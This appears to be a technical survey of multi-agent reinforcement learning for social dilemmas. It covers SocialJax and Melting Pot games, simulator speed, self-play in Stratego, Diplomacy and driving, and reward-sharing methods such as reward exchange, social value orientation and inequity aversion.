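A single defector ruined the open version of Commons Harvest. Defectors tend to take the last apple in a patch, which destroys the patch permanently, while the trained cooperators hold back and leave more apples for the defectors. Scaling up increases this risk because a larger group is more likely to include a defector. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of being one, a group of seven has no defectors 70% of the time, but a group of 20 only 36% of the time. The closed version withstood one defector because, after emptying one room, the defector had to find the entrance to the other.

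In Clean Up, apples grew only when at least three agents cooperated by cleaning. An agent that cleans alone or with one other gets no reward for it, but a third cleaner may benefit because it makes the apples grow. Once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the orchard. Selfish learners rarely get past the stage where too few agents clean, which fits their return of zero. Agapiou and colleagues likewise found that only agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random in Clean Up.

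The minimum of three cooperators may be consistent with two cleaners being best in Melting Pot, because the maps differ and a trained cooperator may spend part of its time picking apples.

Some of these measurements don't match the games' usual labels. Guo and colleagues list Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, which should have fear but no greed, yet their diagram shows mainly greed. Cooperators neglect the iron, so a defector can collect more of it.

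Coins is more puzzling because it is supposed to be a prisoner's dilemma, but in the diagram an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator. Under the rules, an agent that takes its partner's coin gains a point and loses nothing, and Agapiou and colleagues state that defecting is the best response to a partner who always cooperates. One possible explanation is that the diagram compares two particular trained policies and the defectors were worse at collecting coins. A more demanding test would train a new agent for its own reward against fixed cooperators, to see whether it learns to earn more by defecting.

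*OpenSocialJax* replaced trained networks with language models in five-agent versions of two of the games. Some models were instructed to care about the group, which made them cooperators, and others to care only about their own score, which made them defectors. This version of Commons Harvest had greed as well as the fear that Guo and colleagues found. Clean Up again had greed without fear, but a lone cooperator earned more than an agent did when everyone defected, so one cleaner was enough to make some apples grow. The motives an experimenter finds therefore depend on the version of the game and on the policies used to measure them.

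### Games and metrics that mislead

A small change in the rules can remove a dilemma altogether. In SocialJax's Clean Up, the probability that an apple grows back depends on the fraction $f$ of the river that is polluted:

$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{f - \theta_d}{\theta_r - \theta_d},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum growth rate. The paper describes $\theta_d$ as the lower threshold and $\theta_r$ as the upper one. With these labels, apples would grow faster as the river gets dirtier, so nobody would have a reason to clean. The labels are probably swapped, since the formula works as intended if $\theta_d is the higher threshold. A researcher who rebuilt the game from the description could end up with no dilemma, but a Schelling diagram would reveal the mistake.

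The closed version of Commons Harvest can stop being a social dilemma during play. An agent that guards its room has the apples there to itself. According to Agapiou and colleagues, this turns a hard multi-agent problem into several easier single-agent ones. Sustainable harvesting in this version may therefore show that agents can defend territory rather than share it.

A game meant to test reciprocity may also contain a shortcut for agents without memory. Responding to what a partner did earlier normally takes memory, but some games leave visible evidence of it. In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that plants berries takes on their colour, so the others can see what it did without remembering it. Critics have made a similar objection to the Coin Game, a small version of Coins. To check for a shortcut, an experimenter can train agents without memory on the same game. If they do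 as well as agents with memory, success in the game doesn't show that an agent keeps track of how others behaved.

Some measures of cooperation give high scores to agents that do nothing. For Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map, which stays high if nobody picks any. In the open version, agents trained to put others' rewards first left about 38 apples and earned 255 points, while agents with a common reward left about 24 and earned 420. The first group looks more cooperative by apple count, even though it earned much less. Papers therefore need to report the group's return alongside any behavioural measure.

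Comparing agents with a random player can mislead too. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled scores so that a random agent usually got 0 and an agent trained for the specific test got 1. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every algorithm appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of its skilled partners.

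### Simulation speed

The game's speed limits what researchers can test. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, and repeating the experiment or testing other group sizes and training methods multiplies the amount of training. A Schelling diagram requires more runs to train the cooperators and defectors.

SocialJax uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. A programmer writes the rules of a game as a function that takes the current state and the agents' actions and returns the next state and rewards. JAX can then apply that function to thousands of copies of the game at once, without moving data between the GPU and the CPU.

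Guo and colleagues measured the speed of both suites, in steps per second, on a machine with one A100 GPU and 14 processor cores. The agents acted at random, so the figures cover simulation but not learning.

| Game | Melting Pot 2.0, one copy | SocialJax, one copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| **Clean Up** | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |
| **Commons Harvest** | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
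| **Coop Mining** | 3,600 | 1,900 | 1,500,000 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 4,100 | 1,500 | 1,200,000 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 4,500 | 2,200 | 2,700,000 |

For Clean Up, a billion steps take about 103 hours at 2,700 steps per second and about 27 minutes at 610,000. The gain comes entirely from running many copies, since a single copy is slower in SocialJax than in Melting Pot. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) also found some single JAX games slower than ordinary Python versions. Adding copies eventually helps less, and in Clean Up, going from 1,024 to 4,096 raises the speed by only about 40%.

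The comparison somewhat favors SocialJax, because Melting Pot can also run several copies at once. If each of the 14 cores ran one copy of Clean Up at full speed, together they would run about 37,800 steps per second and finish a billion steps in about seven hours. SocialJax would then be about 16 times as fast rather than 226 times.

### Why training speeds up less than simulation

Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax can train agents on Coins for a billion steps in about 3 hours. They estimate, by extrapolating from measured frame rates, that the same number of steps in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 with Stable-Baselines3, two general-purpose training libraries. Compared with RLlib, SocialJax trains agents about 50 times as fast and simulates Coins about 280 times as fast.

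A faster simulator speeds up training by a smaller factor because the computer also has to run the agents' networks to choose actions and then update those networks. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a suite of competitive team games, runs 1,024 parallel games at 50,416 game steps per second with random actions and 29,878 during training on the same GPU, or about 20 and 33 microseconds per step. If the extra 14 microseconds or so are spent running and updating the networks, even instant simulation would raise the training speed to only about 73,000 steps per second, less than two and a half times the current figure.

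The same reasoning suggests that faster simulation explains little of the gain in Coins. At 12,000 steps per second, one Melting Pot copy simulates a billion steps in about 23 hours, so removing that time from the 150 hours would still leave 127. Smaller observations probably account for some of the rest, since a Melting Pot image contains 23,232 numbers and the SocialJax window has 121 squares. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference kept them from matching the network settings. Their estimates of the training gain also vary, with 50 to 140 times for Clean Up in the main text and 30 to 800 times overall in an appendix.

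*Assistax* (2025), a suite for assistive robotics, treats its raw simulation speed as an upper bound on the possible gain. A typical training run of 40 million steps took about 20 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours in an older suite. The paper calls this 25-fold gain a rough indication because the training software also differed.

Comparisons of simulator speed should use the same hardware or report its effect separately. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of hardware for a strategy game. A JAX version of the simulator ran 78 times as fast as the earlier one on the same processor. Moving it to a GPU multiplied its speed by about 63, for a total speedup of about 4,900 times.

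Speed figures also depend on what counts as a step. *NetForge RL* (2026), a cyber-defence simulator, distinguishes environment steps, which advance the whole game once, from agent steps, which count each agent's action. Clean Up has seven agents, so its 610,000 environment steps per second amount to about 4.3 million agent steps per second. NetForge RL's fast version reaches 250,000 environment steps per second on a laptop, against 144 for the original, partly because it simulates a simpler game without features such as the text logs.

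Adding agents may barely slow simulation. With 20 agents, SocialJax's Commons Harvest ran at 780,000 steps per second, almost the same as with seven. Clean Up ran at 1.3 million, more than twice its speed with seven, so something besides the number of agents probably differed between the tests. The tests used random actions and measured only speed, whereas training 20 agents also means processing nearly three times as many observations per step as training seven.

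OpenSocialJax is one of the few accelerated suites from 2025 and 2026 that focus on mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. It varies the maps and hides some of the rules, such as which pairs of tools clean which waste. Each of its two games has more than 57 million possible rule sets. The rules stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps each, so agents can learn them as they play. OpenSocialJax tests language models and describes training agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. With five language models choosing an action at every step, an episode can require 10,000 model calls, so a faster simulator does little to shorten the experiment.

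## Training for large strategy games with self-play, leagues and human data

With a fast simulator, researchers can train agents over millions of games against copies of themselves. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at several large strategy games. But most of those games have two sides with opposed interests, and the same training can fail when a player also needs to cooperate with strangers.

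### Self-play and leagues

In plain self-play, one network controls every player and learns from all sides of each game. Its opponents improve as it does, so the games get harder without anyone designing a curriculum. But training can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, never becoming hard to beat.

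One remedy is to train against earlier opponents as well as the current one. In fictitious play, each new policy learns to beat the average of the policies before it. A league adds opponents with specialized roles. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes the league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, as a pool of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. Main agents train to beat all opponents, main exploiters train to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses in the whole pool.

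Three systems from 2019 showed what these methods could do with enough computing power. AlphaStar started from human games and trained its league for 44 days, using 32 specialised chips for each agent in training. It reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 without human games. It played against its current self and past versions, with rewards its designers had tuned by hand, and beat the world champions after ten months of training. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, computed a basic strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, refined it by searching ahead during play, and beat professional players.

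### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v$, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can hold it to. Suppose two training runs find different equilibria, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$. Strategy $x$ earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and $y'$ holds any opponent to at most $v$, so $x$ against $y'$ earns exactly $v$. Strategies from separate runs can therefore be paired without changing the average payoff. In a balanced game, where $v = 0$, an agent that has found an equilibrium doesn't lose on average to anyone, including people it has never played against.

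Agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners when a game requires coordination. If two players each choose left or right and score a point only when they match, both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria. An agent from a run that settled on left scores nothing with an agent from a run that settled on right, although each scores perfectly with copies of itself. More training can't help, because both runs have already converged.

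With three or more players, the problem can arise even when the payoffs add up to zero, because two players may gain together at a third's expense and have to agree on how. Self-play can still work without the guarantee, as it did in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Team games can also be close to two-player games. In Dota 2, for example, the ten players form two opposed teams whose members share all their information.

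### Stratego and Generals.io

Since 2025, researchers have reached superhuman play in two-player games at a small fraction of the earlier cost. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepNash, from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on an online platform but did not surpass the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him.

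Ataraxos learns by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a simple random policy. The penalty and the size of each learning step start large and shrink together, which damps the circling. Before each move, the program also searches:

1. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far.
2. The program plays out each candidate move under many such guesses, using its own policy for both sides.
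3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are and shifts probability towards the moves that led to better ones.
4. It picks its move at random according to the new probabilities, so that it stays hard to predict.

In the match, this took about 1.26 seconds per move. The main training run used 16 H100 GPUs for a week, at about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and with 1/30 as many games. Sokota and colleagues also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and *dou dizhu*, a card game for three. Neither game has mixed motives, because the Hanabi players share one score and two of the *dou dizhu* players form a team against the third.

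A league isn't always necessary. In Generals.io, a strategy game in which players expand across a grid they can only partly see, an agent trained only against its current self, without human games, and was rewarded only for winning or losing. Players moving at random almost never found the opponent's base, so training began with the bases close together and gradually moved them apart. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator also supports team games and free-for-alls, but all the learning results are for one-against-one games.

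### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a unit often needs support from another unit, which can belong to a rival, to take a defended region. Players therefore have to cooperate to make progress, although only one can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

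If nobody wins, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

A Diplomacy player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders per turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built DORA, an agent that handles this many combinations without human data. One network proposes a short list of promising orders for each player, and another predicts how good the resulting positions would be. The program then approximates an equilibrium among the listed orders, and both networks learn from the result. To find good orders missing from the list, it makes small changes to the orders of neighbouring units and keeps those that improve the expected score.

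In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Its policy was still far from an equilibrium. Agents that Bakhtin and colleagues trained only to beat DORA won up to 90.5% of their games against it, so an agent can beat top human players and still have weaknesses.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games. The human-started agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

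| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **DORA, first run** | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| **DORA, second run** | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| **SearchBot** | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| **Human-started agent** | SearchBot | 36.3% |

If two agents differed only in skill, the stronger one would score above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one. This happened with the human-started agent and SearchBot. But DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% among copies of the other, as did two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed. A difference in skill can't explain that. The likely cause is that each run had learned its own conventions, such as which of two units attacks and which supports it. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so an outsider that expects the opposite arrangement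 gets no benefit from its allies.

### Keeping the policy close to human play

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus to win while staying close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate human moves. During self-play, each player then maximised

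$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau$ is the imitation policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's policy $\pi$ departs from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action $a$ has expected score $Q(a)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

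Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, and B is worth one percentage point more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent chooses B 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.001$, it almost always chooses B. The agent therefore follows human habits unless it can gain a lot by departing from them, so it keeps the human convention when another is equally good.

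Diplodocus plans as if the other players had different values of $\lambda$, ranging from strong to very human-like play. It then chooses its own moves with a low $\lambda$, so it can exploit mistakes while still modeling others as following human conventions.

Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

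| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| **Best-ranked human** | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| **BRBot** | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| **DORA** | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of $\lambda$ used in training. BRBot learned only to beat the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer, at about 2.8 standard errors. The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

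Starting from human data was not enough by itself. In games among a mixed group of AI agents, an agent that began with human-trained networks and then trained without the penalty scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%. When the researchers kept its move suggestions fixed at their human-trained starting point during self-play, it scored 20%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which trained with the penalty throughout, scored 28% and 29%.

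### Cicero and later work on Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a planning system with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and chose moves that suited both Cicero and its partners (Meta, 2022). The language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on more than 40,000 human games, then wrote messages to match the plan.

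Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and sent about 130 messages per game. According to Meta, it scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Gizmodo reported that it also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

These results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. In 2024, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* examined this in about two dozen more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but mainly through strategy, and it struggled with deception and persuasion. A high score in a game that rewards cooperation is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good at persuading others to cooperate.

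Later work has tried general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the no-press game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested models without any special training in the full game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Error rates were 6 to 14%, and testing one model cost between $15 and $250. OpenAI's o3 beat the open model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Since the opponents were all copies of one language model, the benchmark doesn't show how these models would do against people or Cicero.

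### Self-play driving

Driving has the same mix of motives as Diplomacy, because drivers have their own destinations but need to follow shared conventions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is not zero-sum.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users in each world, all controlled by one network of six million parameters. Each road user had its own random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Road users couldn't see each other's weights, so the policy had to cope with the full range of behaviour.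 Training took under ten days on eight GPUs and cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

Without further training, the policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of the collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They also report an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents when the policy drove among copies of itself, but this doesn't measure its safety among people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used a similarly broad self-play approach, but its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

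The random weights and tuned rewards help produce ordinary driving, but they take a lot of work to design. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a much simpler reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They added a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate human drivers, and varied the amount of human driving data used to train that policy. The score in the table is the share of agents that reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road, when driving among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving.

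| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| **10 minutes** | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| **30 minutes** | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| **3 hours** | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| **30 hours** | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving without self-play still had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But adding the data also made the self-play agents leave the road more often, so their overall score hardly changed with 30 minutes of data and fell with ten minutes. The other vehicles in the test were recorded and couldn't react to the agent, so the test measures whether the agent fits in with human driving, but not how people would respond to it.

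*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the anchor instead. Other researchers are still trying to train agents without human data. *SHRED* (2026), for example, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving.

### When to use human data

Self-play is a reasonable first choice for a game between two opposed sides. The Generals.io result suggests trying plain self-play before building a league, and training an exploiter against the finished agent to look for weaknesses. Self-play can also be enough when agents will only meet copies of themselves, as in a warehouse where one company runs all the robots, because conventions that other agents wouldn't understand then do no harm.

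Agents that have to cooperate with people need some source of human conventions, and the Diplomacy results suggest keeping that source's influence throughout training. The driving results suggest that a small amount of human data can be enough when a simulator supplies the rest of the experience. But a penalty for departing from human play doesn't resolve a social dilemma by itself, because if the people in the data defect, the penalty pulls the agent towards defecting too.

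The simplest way to check for private conventions without human players is to train several agents with different random seeds and have them play together. If each does worse among copies of another than equally skilled players should, as the two runs of DORA did, they have probably learned incompatible conventions. With recordings of human games, an experimenter can also track how often the agent's preferred move matches the human one. In Diplomacy, this match rate fell during training for DORA but stayed high for Diplodocus-High, even as Diplodocus-High's score improved. If an agent's score against copies of itself rises while its match rate falls, the experimenter has a reason to test it with players it did not train with before training it further.

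## Changing the agents' rewards so that they cooperate

Human data can teach an agent a game's conventions, but it gives the agent no reason to cooperate when defecting earns a higher reward. A more direct approach is to change the reward each agent learns from, so that helping the group also raises the agent's own total. Researchers then judge the group by its original rewards, such as the number of apples it picked. The methods differ in what an agent must know about the others and in who is allowed to change its reward.

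### Sharing rewards in fixed proportions

In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other $N-1$ agents. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

With $s = 1$, agents have individual rewards. With $s = 1/N$, every agent gets the group's average, which creates the same incentives as a common reward. Both common reward and reward exchange require someone who knows every agent's reward and controls what each agent receives.

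In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this reference, exchanging rewards makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the partner does, once $s$ falls below 2/3. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and −3(1 − s) by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3s by cooperating and −2 by defecting. At $s = 2/3$, the agent gives its partner's reward half the weight of its own.

Keeping that weight in a larger group means giving away much more. If an agent weighs each other agent's reward at a fraction $\rho$ of its own, it keeps

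$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \rho(N-1)}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the agent keeps 2/3 of its reward in a group of two, 1/4 in a group of seven and about 2% in a group of a hundred. In the largest group, the reward it learns from depends almost entirely on what the other 99 agents earned.

Guo and colleagues trained agents in SocialJax at several values of $\rho$, which they call the exchange ratio. The table gives the group's return, measured in the original rewards.

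| Game | Agents | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 2 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 7 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Commons Harvest: Closed** | 7 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| **Commons Harvest: Partnership** | 7 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Coop Mining** | 6 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
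| **Gift Refinement** | 5 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 4 or 5 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Agents in Coop Mining needed little reward exchange to cooperate, while those in Gift Refinement and the open version of Commons Harvest did best with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in Gift Refinement. But a gift in that game turns one token into three, so giving a token is more rewarding than consuming it once the ratio exceeds 1/3. The low returns at 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore come from difficulty in learning to give.

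In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 under partial exchange but only 970 under a common reward, probably because it is harder to tell which action earned a shared reward (the credit assignment problem). An agent with a common reward can also benefit while doing nothing. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent's own apples count twice as much as another agent's, so picking is easier to learn. The agent still has a reason to clean because it gets some reward from the others' apples. Agents cleaned about as many tiles under partial exchange as under a common reward (107 and 110), so the extra return probably came from better picking. The runs at 0.5 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 340.

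### How much sharing a game requires

The self-interest level is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating. It is 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma above and $r/N$ in the public goods game, where it falls as the group grows if $r$ stays fixed.

A Markov game has no payoff table from which to calculate this number. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents:

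1. Train a single agent, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. All agents have individual rewards, so they first learn how the game works and then tend to become selfish.
2. Introduce reward exchange and continue training the same agents while lowering $s$ in steps.
3. At each value of $s$, measure the group's total reward over five training runs.
4. Choose the largest $s$ whose average total is not statistically worse than the best one.

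Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because exchange has to draw them out of behaviour they have already learned.

In seven-agent Commons Harvest, the total reward was 295 at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, so Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between those values. For Clean Up, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29. An agent therefore has to weight another agent's reward at about 0.4 times its own in Commons Harvest and 0.5 times in Clean Up. The Clean Up figure matches the best ratio in SocialJax, but the Commons Harvest figure doesn't, because agents in SocialJax's open Commons Harvest did best with a common reward. The two experiments used different maps, training procedures and criteria, so an estimate for one version of a game may not apply to another.

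In the first training stage of Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. A single agent did best. Even after exchange restored cooperation, seven agents together picked fewer apples than one agent alone, so they would have picked more if six had stayed in a corner while one harvested. Exchange had removed much of the conflict of interest, but the agents still got in each other's way.

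Willis and colleagues found that a third game, Externality Mushrooms, wasn't a social dilemma. Its five agents can eat mushrooms that reward only the eater or mushrooms that reward everyone, and each kind grows back as agents eat it. Eating the shared kind was best even for a selfish agent, because more of them grew back and the agent got part of the reward when others ate them. Agents learned this only if they had first trained in smaller groups, and reward exchange then brought no further gain. In SocialJax's similar Mushrooms game, agents that hadn't trained in smaller groups first raised their score from 232 to 415 with exchange. Exchange may have made up for poor learning there, rather than resolving a conflict of interest.

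### Preferences about how rewards are divided

Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how much a person cares about their own outcome relative to other people's. In SocialJax, each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and pays a penalty, with weight $w$, for missing it:

$$U_i = r_i - w\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right|$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the other agents' average reward. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for an equal split, and one with a target of 90° puts the others first. If an agent earns 3 points and the others average 1, its angle is about 18°, so with a target of 45° it receives a penalty for being ahead.

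| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| **Coop Mining** | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

A target of 45° was almost enough in two-player Coins but did little in the seven-agent games. One possible reason is that a group can split its rewards equally while everyone earns very little. Guo and colleagues also chose the penalty weight for the 90° target and reused it for the other angles, which may have disadvantaged them.

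Inequity aversion penalises differences in rewards directly. Edward Hughes and colleagues brought it from economics into sequential social dilemmas in 2018. Each agent's recent success is a running sum of its rewards, $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$, in which the decay rate $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ make older rewards count less. The agent then learns from

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

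The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for earning less than another player, and $\beta$ the penalty for earning more. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator gets $0 - 3\beta$ instead of 0, so greed disappears once $\beta$ exceeds 1/3. But the exploited player gets $-3 - 3\alpha$ instead of $-3$, which strengthens fear. With $\beta$ above 1/3, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

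Both methods need every agent's reward, and comparing rewards can make defection more attractive when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player gets 5 points less than the first player would in the same position. Mutual cooperation gives the first player −1 and the second −6. If the second player defects while the first cooperates, they get −3 and −5, so the second player gains 1 point by defecting. If the second player is inequity-averse, defecting also helps by narrowing the gap from 5 points to 2, and the gain rises to 1 + 3α.

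The paper's remedy is to rescale each agent's running sum by its own lowest and highest values so far:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

Both players then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so the false gap disappears. The method also gives agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social preference, and it replaces global information about rewards with local feedback. In games with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster than with the original methods. However, the range depends on experience, so an agent that has never done well may appear better off than it is.

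### Gifts, learned incentives and contracts

Agents can also reward each other for particular actions. In gifting, each agent has an extra action that rewards another agent. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent learns how much to reward others for their actions, which it must be able to observe. Agent $i$ then gets $r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j(a_i)$, where $x_j(a_i)$ is the reward agent $j$ gives it for action $a_i$. Another method, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed size $x$.

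Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that payments of a fixed size can stop working when the game's rewards change. They propose a method called DRIVE, in which payments depend on differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward $u_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference $\Delta_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i$, where $\bar u_j$ is its own recent average. The agent then learns from

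$$U_i = u_i + \min_j \Delta_{ij} - \min_j \Delta_{ji}$$

If one player keeps exploiting the other in the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3, so the exploiter's reward falls from 0 to −3 and the victim's rises from −3 to 0. The table compares this with a token of 2 and with a contract that fines a player 2 for defecting against a cooperator.

| Payoff to a player | Original | Token of 2 | DRIVE | Contract |
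|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **It cooperates, the other defects** | −3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **It defects, the other cooperates** | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| **Both defect** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

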